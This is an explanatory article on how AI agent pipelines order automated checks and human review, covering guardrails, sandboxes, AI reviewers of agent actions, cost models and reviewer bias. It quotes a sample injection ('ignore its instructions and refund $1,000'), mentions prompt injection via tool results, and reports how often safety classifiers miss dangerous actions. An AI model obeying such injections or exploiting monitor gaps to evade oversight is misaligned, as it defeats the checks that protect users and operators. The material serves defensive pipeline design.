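# The order of automated checks and human review in AI agent pipelines

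## Agent pipelines and the checks inside them

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works toward a goal by choosing and using tools, such as a database query, a web browser or a payment service. Companies use agents to answer customers, change program code, fill in forms and move records between business systems. An agent's mistake can cause someone to lose money or data, so developers place checks between an agent's proposed action and its effect. Software performs some of these checks and people perform others. The agent pipeline is the sequence of steps from proposal to effect, including these checks.

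Definitions of "agent" differ. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, an agent has three components: a model that reasons, tools that let it act, and instructions for how it should behave. A simple chatbot falls outside this definition because its model does not control the steps of the work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys the public documentation of 30 widely used products and includes only systems with four properties: they can do most of a task alone, they can break a broad goal into steps, their tools can change something outside the conversation, and they are general enough to handle loose instructions.

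### What an agent proposes

A language model cannot run anything by itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model emits a structured request, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then makes another request or finishes. Each request, known as a tool call, contains the tool's name, an identifier that links the later result to the call, and an input that must fit a schema, which is a fixed description of the permitted fields (Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has the full format). Most of the checks in a pipeline run between the request and its execution. With some tools, the company using them cannot check the request before it runs. For example, Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, and the customer's software can usually detect a search only after it is over.

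Code changes and documents remain proposals after an agent has written them. A coding agent that edits a file has already executed a tool call, but the edit doesn't affect anyone else until someone merges it into the shared code. Similarly, a drafted letter has no effect until someone sends it. The important boundary for this kind of work is the merge or the sending, so a check can still prevent harm if it runs after the edit but before that step.

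### One refund, from request to payment

Suppose that a customer of an online shop writes that her blender arrived broken and asks for her money back. The shop's support agent has a tool that looks up orders and another, initiate_refund, that pays money out. (The name comes from OpenAI's guide; the rest of the case is invented.)

The first check can run on the customer's message before the model receives it. OpenAI's guide illustrates this step with a diagram in which a customer tells the system to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. Length limits, word filters, a moderation service and two small AI classifiers screen the message before any refund function can run.

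Next the agent looks up the order, and a check can examine the result. Text from outside may contain planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a probe scans tool results and adds a warning when the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

The agent then proposes a call to initiate_refund for order 4417 and $80. Before the call runs, software can examine the fields, a second AI model can judge whether the refund fits the request, and a person can approve or reject it. If the call goes ahead, the payment service can still apply its own limits, such as refusing any refund above the original price. After the refund is paid, a check can cover the service's response and the agent's closing message, perhaps removing a card number, but it cannot reverse the refund.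 Monitoring comes last and might include a nightly comparison of refunds with returned goods.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who use the company's agent software, divides these places between software and people. Guardrails are the automatic checks. Human review pauses the run so that someone can rule on a sensitive action. There are three types of guardrail, and each covers less than its name might suggest:

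- Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain. If a triage agent receives the customer's message and hands the case to a refund agent, an input guardrail on the refund agent never runs.
- Output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer.
- Tool guardrails run before or after each call to the function they belong to. They do not cover built-in tools such as the command shell, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*.

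OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. In the shop, that means next to initiate_refund.

When a tool call needs approval, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and returns the pending call with a saved state. The shop's own application approves or rejects the call, and the same run then resumes from the saved state, whether minutes or days later. The approver doesn't have to be human, since OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to give the approval. Its sample code approves every pending call in a loop. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but if a developer copied the code unchanged, nobody would review the calls.

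### Automated validation

Automated validation is any check that software runs, and its kinds differ mostly in the information they work from.

Format and permission rules use the fields of the call and records they can look up. They can check that $80 is a number, that order 4417 exists and belongs to this customer, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the agent's account may issue refunds, but they cannot check whether the blender was really broken. Given the same facts, they always return the same result.

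Rules can also sort actions into risk tiers, which determine which checks apply. OpenAI's guide suggests rating each tool low, medium or high risk according to whether it can write as well as read, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The baseline in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, requires no approval for reading, one reviewer for low-risk writing, and stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. AWS wants fixed rules to determine the final tier, because text that misleads the agent could also mislead a language model that reads it. OpenAI mentions large refunds as a case for human oversight, while AWS lists financial transactions of any size, so the shop has to decide for itself which tier $80 belongs in.

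Tests run the work and compare the result with an expected one. They suit code better than single actions. If a coding agent rewrites the shop's refund calculator, a test can confirm that an $80 order still yields an $80 refund. It can't show whether the calculator handles an untested case correctly, such as an order paid half by voucher.

A sandbox limits what an action can reach when it runs. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its coding agent, distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which sets when it must ask for approval. The shop's equivalent of a sandbox would be a payment credential that works only for refunds to the original card. A sandbox does not check an action's purpose, so this one would still allow a refund to the wrong customer's original card. The sandbox can also determine whether later checks happen. Codex has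 an AI reviewer for approval requests, but it does not review routine actions that the sandbox already allows. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing or similar isolation for only 9 of the 30 products they examined, though a product may have protections that its maker does not publish.

The remaining kind of check is an AI model that judges the action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that a persuasive justification cannot sway the verdict, and removes tool results because they might contain planted instructions. The classifier can then judge whether the user's words authorise a particular action, which fixed rules handle badly. However, this design prevents it from tracing where a detail came from. If the customer wrote only "my blender", a classifier of this design cannot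 confirm that order 4417 is the blender, though a one-line database rule can. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a similar arrangement for Codex, where a separate agent handles approvals at the sandbox boundary in place of the user.

Such models are automated validation, although developers often present them as stand-ins for a human approver. A pipeline that relies on one has no human review of the actions the model covers.

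### Human review

Human review is a person's decision to approve, reject or change something before it takes effect. It can cover a single action, a plan or a finished piece of work. In the shop, a supervisor might approve the $80 for order 4417, approve a plan to refund every buyer from a faulty batch of blenders, or read the completed list of those refunds before the payment run.

People can review an agent's individual actions, its plan, or its finished work. Someone reviewing a single action sees the exact call but little of its purpose, while someone reviewing a plan sees the purpose but not the calls that will follow. Finished work shows both, but reviewing it protects people only if the work has not yet had any effect outside the pipeline. Claude Code offers all three kinds of review. According to Anthropic's documentation of its permission modes, users can approve most actions one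 by one, approve a plan before editing begins, or let file edits proceed and inspect the differences afterwards.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Part of the gap is probably due to approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention after many similar and mostly harmless requests, but the figures alone are not enough to determine how much. Most prompts concern safe commands that deserve approval, and a user may reject a sound plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants.

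A supervisor who receives only "initiate_refund, 4417, $80" has very little to review. AWS recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action along with the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the possible consequences, with the main factors highlighted. For the blender refund, that could include the order record, the customer's photograph and any earlier refunds.

### Gates, timing and failure

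A gate is a check that must pass before the next step can run, while a monitor only records or warns. For example, a duplicate-refund rule is a gate if the payment service cannot issue a refund until the rule passes, and a monitor if the rule only adds a line to the next day's report.

A blocking check finishes before the next step starts, while a parallel check runs alongside it. If the fraud check is blocking, the agent doesn't start on the blender case until the customer's message has passed. If the check runs in parallel, the agent may have paid out the $80 before the check finishes. OpenAI's guardrail software supports both modes. Input guardrails run in parallel by default, so the agent may already have run a tool when the guardrail stops it. Parallel checks save time, and this risk is acceptable when the agent can only read data.

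A check may give no answer because it has crashed, timed out or was never installed. A pipeline that fails open continues, and one that fails closed stops. If the fraud service is down, the shop's pipeline pays the $80 in the first case and holds it in the second. Product names for these modes can be misleading. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library describes a default "fail-safe" mode that actually fails open, because it treats a guardrail that cannot execute as having found no violation. The "fail-secure" mode raises an error instead. When Claude Code asks Anthropic's server to review an action and gets no verdict, it fails closed and denies the action. Human review needs the same decision, because reviewers aren't always available. AWS's usual fallback is to block the operation when nobody responds in time.

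### Miss rate and false alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a check separates good items from bad:

- miss rate = faulty items let through ÷ all faulty items
- false alarm rate = sound items stopped ÷ all sound items

Suppose 1,000 proposed refunds include 50 that are wrong. A check stops 40 of the wrong refunds and 19 of the 950 sound ones. Its miss rate is 10/50, or 20% of the wrong refunds, and its false alarm rate is 19/950, or 2% of the sound ones. Although the false alarm rate is only 2%, nearly a third of the 59 refunds it stops are sound.

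Lowering one of the two rates usually raises the other, as Anthropic's figures for its auto mode classifier show. A fast first stage, which Anthropic tuned to err toward blocking, missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and stopped 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines the actions the first has flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 actions but the miss rate on only 52, so sampling error alone would allow a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%. Human reviewers also make both kinds of error, but few organisations have measured how often.

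### The usual order and three departures from it

In the usual order, the agent proposes an action, software validates it, a person reviews it, a tool executes it and the system monitors the result. This reserves human attention for what software cannot settle. The blender refund would pass the rules and the AI judge, then go to the supervisor, the payment service and finally the nightly comparison. OpenAI's instructions for cybersecurity agents follow the same sequence. Software first compares the proposed action with the written scope of the job, then a separate policy component or reviewer examines it. Out-of-scope actions stop there, while ambiguous or high-risk ones wait for a person. Any action that runs is subject to independent limits, and the system records the outcome.

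Few pipelines send every action through every step. Staufer and colleagues found command-line agents that ask for confirmation before editing files or running commands, and browser agents that ask only before actions such as logging in or paying. Monitoring was less consistent. Ten of the 30 products showed detailed traces of what the agent had done, while 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hit a rate limit.

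A pipeline can depart from the usual order in three ways. In a reversed order, the supervisor approves the $80 refund before the duplicate-refund rule runs. In a pipeline without automated validation, the agent's proposal goes straight to the supervisor, who alone checks the order number, the amount and the reason. In a pipeline without human review, the software pays the refund as soon as it passes the automated checks. This last design is common and often deliberate. Six of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined can run business agents that start on an event, such as a new email, and finish without human involvement. Two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the one from Browser Use, gave users no way to intervene once a task had begun.

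## Choosing the order of the checks

Under simple assumptions, running automated validation before human review, as is usual, stops no more faults than the reverse order. Its main advantage is that people have less to read, and how much less depends on how much the software rejects.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes 1,000 refunds, 50 of them faulty. Automated validation stops 80% of the faulty refunds and wrongly stops 2% of the sound ones. The supervisor rejects 70% of the faulty refunds and wrongly rejects 1% of the sound ones. The shop pays only the refunds that pass both checks. Suppose also that the checks err independently, that neither changes a refund, and that each gives the same result wherever it comes in the pipeline.

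If validation runs first, the supervisor reads the remaining 941 refunds and rejects 7 of the 10 faulty ones, so the shop pays 3 faulty refunds. If the supervisor goes first, she rejects 35 of the 50 faulty refunds, and validation stops 12 of the 15 she missed. The shop again pays 3, because 50 × 0.2 × 0.3 gives the same result in any order.

| Arrangement | Refunds the supervisor reads | Faulty refunds paid | Sound refunds stopped |
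|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, then supervisor | 941 | 3 | 28 |
| Supervisor, then validation | 1,000 | 3 | 28 |
| Validation only | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Supervisor only | 1,000 | 15 | about 10 |

The figure of three depends on the software and the supervisor making errors independently. If the supervisor tends to miss the same faults as the software, perhaps because both rely on the same incorrect order record, as many as 10 faulty refunds could get through. If they never miss the same fault, none would. The number is the same whichever check comes first, as long as the result of each check on a given refund doesn't depend on its position. Order can change the cost, but it can change the outcome only by changing the information available for a check, what is examined or how carefully a person looks.

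### The cheapest order

When an item must pass every check, the pipeline can stop at the first rejection, and each early rejection saves the price of the later checks. Let c be the cost of running a check on one item, and q the share of all incoming items that the check would reject if it ran first. With V for validation and R for the reviewer, the expected cost per item is:

- validation first: c_V + (1 − q_V) × c_R
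- reviewer first: c_R + (1 − q_R) × c_V

Both expressions contain c_V + c_R, so the comparison comes down to what each order saves: q_V × c_R with validation first, and q_R × c_V with the reviewer first. Validation should go first when its saving is the larger. Dividing both savings by q_V × q_R turns this condition into

c_V / q_V < c_R / q_R

Each ratio is the average cost of one rejection, and the check with the lower ratio goes first. If the checks' results are independent, the same comparison orders a longer list. Swapping two neighbouring checks changes nothing before or after them, so a builder can keep making swaps that lower the cost until the ratios rise from the start of the pipeline to the end. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) traces this rule to separate derivations by Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969). Ünlüyurt's review of later research, *Sequential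 testing problem* (2025), says the cost can be time as well as money.

Suppose validation costs $0.01 per refund and the supervisor's review costs $2 per refund. Validation rejects 59 of the 1,000 refunds, at $0.17 per rejection. Reviewing first, the supervisor would reject about 45, at roughly $45 per rejection. Running validation first costs $10 for the software and $1,882 for the supervisor to review the other 941 refunds, a total of $1,892. The reverse order costs about $2,010, so running validation first saves about 6%.

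The saving grows with the share of bad work. If 600 of the 1,000 refunds were faulty, validation would reject 488 refunds, 480 faulty and 8 sound, and the supervisor would read only 512. The total would be $1,034 instead of $2,006, or about 48% less. When validation costs very little, the saving is close to the share of items it rejects. A team whose agent is new and often wrong therefore saves far more by validating first than a team whose agent rarely errs.

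The order depends on the cost per rejection, not just the cost of running each check. A scan that costs $0.001 but rejects only one refund in 10,000 costs $10 per rejection, so it belongs after the $0.01 validation, though still well before the supervisor. An automated check can also be too expensive to go first. With these figures, that would be true of validation if it cost more than about $2.65 a refund, as a long simulation might.

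Few shops know their rejection rates precisely. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) covers the case where testers know each probability only as a range and want the order with the lowest worst-case cost. For any given order, the worst case has each rate at one end of its range, so the shop can try the lowest and highest rates it considers plausible. The choice is easy here because validation costs $0.01, and starting with the supervisor would be cheaper only if validation rejected fewer than about one refund in 4,500.

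With only two checks, the comparison uses only the share of the full stream that each would reject, so it holds even if their errors are related. Longer pipelines are harder to order. Two rules that both detect duplicate refunds may each reject 3% of the stream when run alone, but whichever runs second will reject almost nothing. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when results depend on each other in this way, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. One method keeps the expected cost within four times the minimum. For a pipeline of five or six checks, it is probably enough to measure what each check rejects among the items that reach it, and to move any check that rejects very little relative to its cost.

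### What the reviewer receives

Besides affecting cost, running validation first changes what the supervisor needs to check. If the software has already confirmed that order 4417 exists, belongs to this customer and hasn't been refunded, she can spend her time on the photograph of the blender, and may well catch more faults. The model above leaves out this effect because it assumes that her verdict would be the same whether she reviewed before or after validation. She may also trust the software's results too much, which is one reason to have a person review first in some cases.

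When validation runs first, she also approves the final version. Suppose instead that she approves the $80 refund, and validation then finds that the blender cost only $72. The agent corrects the amount and proposes the refund again, but her approval was for $80, so she has to review it again. In this reversed order, validation stops about 31 refunds she has already approved. If the agent corrects all 31, she does 1,031 reviews instead of 1,000, leaving aside any refunds she rejected herself.

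Corrections also reduce the direct saving from running validation first. If the agent repairs all 59 refunds that validation stopped, they rejoin the queue and the supervisor still reads 1,000, though she reads each one only once, in its final form. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, extends the cost calculation to items that return for rework after failing a test. A team with a capable agent should also account for rework before it promises a 6% saving.

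The order also appears as an explicit rule in AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* ("SME" stands for subject-matter expert). Automated validation should run before any human approval, so that a change that fails never takes up a reviewer's time. The rule covers changes to the agent itself, such as a new prompt or a new tool, before they reach customers. The automated part includes minimum evaluation scores, tests for behaviour that has got worse, security scans and performance benchmarks. How much human approval follows depends on the risk tier:

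| Tier | Typical changes | Required checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low risk | Minor prompt wording, logging settings | Automated validation |
| 2, medium risk | A new tool integration, a restructured prompt, different model parameters | Automated validation and peer review |
| 3, high risk | More autonomy, a new category of tool, a different model, altered guardrails | Automated validation, then approval by several people, including the technical lead and the business owner |

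AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes a similar arrangement for the actions of a running agent. Low-risk, reversible actions proceed automatically, medium-risk actions proceed while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. An automated filter removes policy violations before reviewers see them, so the reviewers' queue should consist mainly of ambiguous cases. AWS offers no measurements to support the advice in either document, and its reasoning is essentially the cost argument. Unlike the cost rule, however, the tiers keep most items away from the reviewer, including items with nothing wrong with them.

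### Routing by risk

When an agent is usually right, automated checks save a reviewer much more work by deciding which proposals need review than by rejecting bad ones. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 to run without review. The other 720 crossed its boundary and went to the AI reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

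In manual mode, the user would have had to approve or deny all 720 actions. If OpenAI had used the AI reviewer only as a filter, with a person approving everything it passed, that person would still have read 713 actions, only 1% fewer. The sandbox boundary, by contrast, removed almost 93% of all actions from the queue. The further drop from 720 to 3 happened because the AI reviewer gave the approvals itself, so no human reviewed the 713 approved actions. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative and warns that the ratios vary with the use, environment and sandbox configuration.

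Four of the AI reviewer's denials led to a safer route. If a person had approved those actions before the AI reviewer denied them, the approvals would have been for actions that never ran.

Claude Code's auto mode routes actions similarly. Tools that only read or search skip the classifier. Edits to files inside the project also skip it, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. The classifier examines the rest, including shell commands and requests to outside services. Anthropic therefore uses a model's judgement only where an action could do damage that is hard to reverse.

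For the shop, whether human review is worth its price may depend on routing. After validation, the supervisor reads 941 refunds at a cost of $1,882 and stops 7 faulty ones. That is about $269 for each, more than three times the value of an $80 refund. Suppose a fixed rule instead sends her only unusually large refunds and refunds to customers with several earlier claims, and suppose there are 200 of these, containing 7 of the 10 remaining faults. She rejects about 5 of the 7, so the shop pays about 5 faulty refunds instead of 3. Her time now costs $400, or about $82 for each fault she stops.

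This works only if the rule concentrates the faults in the refunds she reviews. A random 200 refunds would contain about 2 of the 10 faulty ones, and she would stop one or two of them for the same $400. Routing can also send a faulty item to the wrong tier, where the reviewer never sees it and can't correct the mistake. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which exempts almost any Python program. To address the same habit, Anthropic drops such broad permissions when a user enters auto mode but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter.

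One safeguard is to keep some ordinary review of the items the software has not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the American food-assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases an AI system had flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the target if the system caught every detectable error, but 17 did if it caught 60%. With ordinary review added, the number fell only from 27 to 25. The drop was smaller because ordinary review can find errors the AI system has missed, though the difference is modest and comes from a simulation.

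Software can also rank the whole queue instead of dividing it, so that the reviewer starts with the most doubtful items and stops when the rest are no longer worth checking. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, tested this on two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas. They had inspected the datasets and found that about 42% of the formulas in each were wrong. They then used a language model to judge each formula and put the ones it flagged as doubtful first. To bring the FOLIO data to 90% accuracy, a reviewer would need to read 20% of the entries in this order, compared with 76% in random order. For MALLS, the figures were 5% and 76%.

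The result is inflated because the calculation assumes a reviewer who corrects every error she reads, and because part of the gain came from the model rewriting the formulas it flagged. Still, the formulas that the model accepted made up around half the data, and more than 97% of them were correct. Brunello and colleagues advise testing the method on a small sample before adopting it, because it depends on a model that seldom flags correct work.

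### When a second check can overturn the first

In the pipelines described so far, an item must pass both checks. Some pipelines look the same on a diagram but let the second check release items that the first has stopped. An item then needs to pass only one check, and the error rates move in the opposite direction.

In Claude Code's two-stage classifier, an action runs if either stage allows it, so adding the slow stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. The slow stage released about 95% of the safe actions that the fast stage had flagged and about a ninth of the dangerous ones. Misses also rose, from 1.8% to 5.7%, when Anthropic tested the classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

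If an action instead had to pass both stages, the miss rate would be at most 6.6%, but the false alarm rate would be at least 8.5%. The slow stage would also have far more work, because it would have to examine the more than 90% of ordinary actions that the fast stage allows. It now examines only the actions that the fast stage flags.

The shop could make the same change without noticing how much it matters, because "automated validation followed by human review" describes the pipeline both before and after. Suppose the supervisor stops reading the refunds that pass validation and instead decides whether to release the 59 that fail. She releases nearly all of the 19 sound refunds but, at her usual miss rate of 30%, also releases 12 of the 40 faulty ones. Validation missed another 10, so the shop now pays 22 faulty refunds, compared with 3 when a refund had to pass both checks. She now reads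 59 refunds instead of 941.

Reversing the order would not fix this. If one approval is enough, the same refunds go out whichever check runs first, and only the cost changes. Ünlüyurt's corresponding rule is to run the checks in increasing order of cost divided by the probability of a pass, because a pass ends the process here. A cheap check that passes most items should therefore run first, as Anthropic's fast stage does. To let fewer faults through, a builder has to change how the pipeline combines the verdicts.

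### Rare faults and the reviewer's attention

The main objection to running validation first is that it may make the reviewer less accurate. If she reviews the refunds before validation, 50 of the 1,000 she sees are faulty. After validation, only 10 of 941 are, or about 1%, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. If this is true of her, her verdicts depend on her place in the pipeline, and the simple model, in which they don't, no longer holds.

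There is strong evidence that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported that searchers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments with the same result for baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards.

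Specialists also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal queue of a hospital screening service, spread over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways, but one would expect radiologists to take more care in the clinic, where they believed all the cases were real patients.

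*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that searchers demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. The average shift was large, about 1.8 standard deviations, but searchers' ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Small studies tended to show the largest shifts, which suggests publication bias, so the true average may be smaller. Demanding more evidence usually reduces false alarms too, so the supervisor would miss more faulty refunds but also refuse fewer honest customers.

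There is less agreement about the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. If they are right, a long, uneventful queue itself contributes to the misses.

Suppose the shop supervisor's catch rate falls from 70% to 50% because faults have become rare. Of the 10 faulty refunds that reach her, the shop then pays 5 instead of 3. If she went first and kept her 70% catch rate, the shop would still pay only 3. Having her go first costs about $118 more but avoids two faulty refunds of $80 each, or $160, so on these figures the reversed order would be slightly better. The two orders break even if her catch rate falls by about 15 percentage points. For larger payments, a smaller fall would justify reversing the order.

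Whether moving from 5% to 1% would cause such a fall is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues compared rare targets with targets that appeared 40% to 60% of the time, and most of their rare conditions lay between 2% and 5%. By that standard, faults are already rare in the unfiltered queue, so having the supervisor review it first would reduce the problem but not remove it. Caruso and colleagues also found that larger gaps in frequency were associated with larger shifts, and the gap here is only four percentage points.

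On the other hand, reviewers may miss far more faults when those faults are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The shop's 10 remaining faults are probably of several kinds, some of which might occur once in 1,000 refunds. A duplicate refund that gets past the duplicate rule could be so rare that the supervisor no longer thinks to look for one.

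It is also unclear how far the findings apply to approving an agent's actions. Most come from people searching images, whereas a supervisor who compares a refund with an order record is doing something closer to classification. The shift was larger when searchers learned after each attempt whether they had been right. In some classification experiments without feedback, which Caruso and colleagues also discuss, people shifted the other way and began to count borderline items as members of the rare category. A supervisor who never hears how her approvals turned out might therefore start to reject sound refunds.

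Labelling data for AI systems might be a closer comparison. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that labellers also missed more as the category they were looking for became rarer. Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced the errors, but not where individuals already missed more than half of the rare items, because the majority was then usually wrong. A second supervisor therefore helps little if both have stopped expecting faults.

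*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists other remedies that had been tried and did not remove the effect, including forcing a delay before each answer, filming the searchers, and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. An approval button that stays grey for five seconds resembles the forced delay and may achieve as little. In the paper's own experiments, adding known targets to the stream reduced misses if the added targets resembled the real ones, although *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding targets was no more sensitive than double screening.

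Routing gives the shop a more direct answer, because it raises the share of faulty refunds among those the supervisor reads. The 200 refunds in the earlier example contain 7 faults, or 3.5%, compared with about 1% in the full queue after validation. If she catches 70% of them, the shop pays about 5 faulty refunds in total. That is no more than if she read all 941 and caught 50% of the faults, and it takes her about a fifth of the time.

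Before it changes anything, the shop should find out why the reviewer's catch rate is low. Validation removes the obvious faults, and the ones that remain may be harder to see. If so, she would miss them in either position, and moving her to the front would not help. To tell whether she misses faults because they are rare or because they are hard to see, the shop would have to compare how often she catches the same faults in each queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms.

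The objection is about the order of the checks and does not justify removing validation. With validation, the shop pays 5 of the 50 faulty refunds, even if the supervisor catches only half of those that reach her. Without validation, she would miss 15 if she caught 70% of them, and she would have to catch 90% to do as well.

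## When a person should look first

Running automated checks before human review is more efficient in most pipelines, but a person should look earlier in four situations. In one, the person and the software evaluate the same item, and the person goes first so that the software's result can't influence her. In the other three, she reviews something else: the validator's rules, the safety of running the check, or the agent's plan. The finished action still has to pass validation and approval after these three early reviews.

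### When the software's verdict would sway the reviewer

If a supervisor sees "low risk" beside a refund, she may check it less carefully and miss the same faults as the software, so their errors are no longer independent. Psychologists call the influence of an early figure or opinion on later judgments "anchoring", and the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it "automation bias".

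In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested the order with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each looked at the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, and could then revise their answers.

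The radiologists who saw the AI's output at once agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered first. Most findings were absent and easy to agree on, so the difference is clearer among findings the AI flagged. Radiologists who saw the output at once reported 71% of these as present, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The flag itself seems to have influenced their answers. The AI flagged findings when its confidence reached 60%, and radiologists who saw its output at once reported 48% of findings just above that threshold but only 20% of those just below. Those who answered first reported 40% and 25%.

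The drawback of answering first was that the radiologists then largely ignored the AI. They revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. They also rated the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% among radiologists who saw the AI at once. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who answered first, 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. The experiment was too small to detect a one-point difference between the groups.

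In a pipeline, how people respond to the software's errors matters more than average accuracy, because any faulty refund that reaches the supervisor after validation is one that validation missed. Fogliato and colleagues report such responses for the findings with the most reliable correct answers. When the AI had overlooked a real finding, radiologists who saw its output immediately missed 27%, and those who answered first missed 25%. When the AI had flagged something that wasn't there, the rates of agreement with it were 41% and 36%, respectively. Chance could explain either difference.

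Other experiments found that wrong advice had much larger effects. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These figures may not apply to a real tool, because the researchers simulated the product and made its first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that false AI findings cut inexperienced readers' "unremarkable" ratings from 63% to 23%, but did not change those of very experienced readers.

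Experiments from 2026 also support having a person look first. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts who had AI advice gave estimates about halfway between their own baseline and the AI's, and the AI's influence was stronger under time pressure. *First Impressions* tested order directly, using product reviews. An AI summary influenced people's ratings more when they saw it before other users' reviews than after them, whereas the users' reviews had the same influence in either position.

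AI advice can also discourage people from admitting doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to judge about 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7%. This matters for the shop because a supervisor who admits she can't tell whether the blender is broken can ask for another photograph.

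None of this proves that reviewers make better decisions when they look first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see a language model's diagnosis before or after giving their own. Physicians using ordinary resources averaged 75%, compared with 85% for those who saw the AI's diagnosis first and 82% for those who gave their own first. Chance could explain the difference between the two AI groups, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9%. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, and when software is more accurate than the reviewer, its influence can raise average accuracy. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* also reports that clinicians' correct answers rarely became wrong after they saw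 the AI's.

Everett and colleagues also found that the person's answer biased the AI. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the model along with the case. Although the developers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of these cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen any answers. The comparison covers only 58 cases, but the remedy is simple. A pipeline meant to provide two independent opinions should also withhold the reviewer's answer from the AI judge.

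Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, used what they call a "manual-first, LLM-second" procedure to avoid automation bias. Human reviewers first extracted all 2,507 comparisons of computational methods from 268 papers. GPT-4 then located the relevant tables and passages, extracted the supporting evidence, compared the numbers with the source and classified each result as agreeing or disagreeing with the human entry. A person settled each disagreement, and the model could not replace a human judgement without explicit review. They did not test the procedure in an experiment, so the paper doesn't show how much bias the order prevented.

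Breast-cancer screening already applies the same principle to two human readers. According to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, routine double reading typically involves two independent interpretations, with arbitration if they differ.

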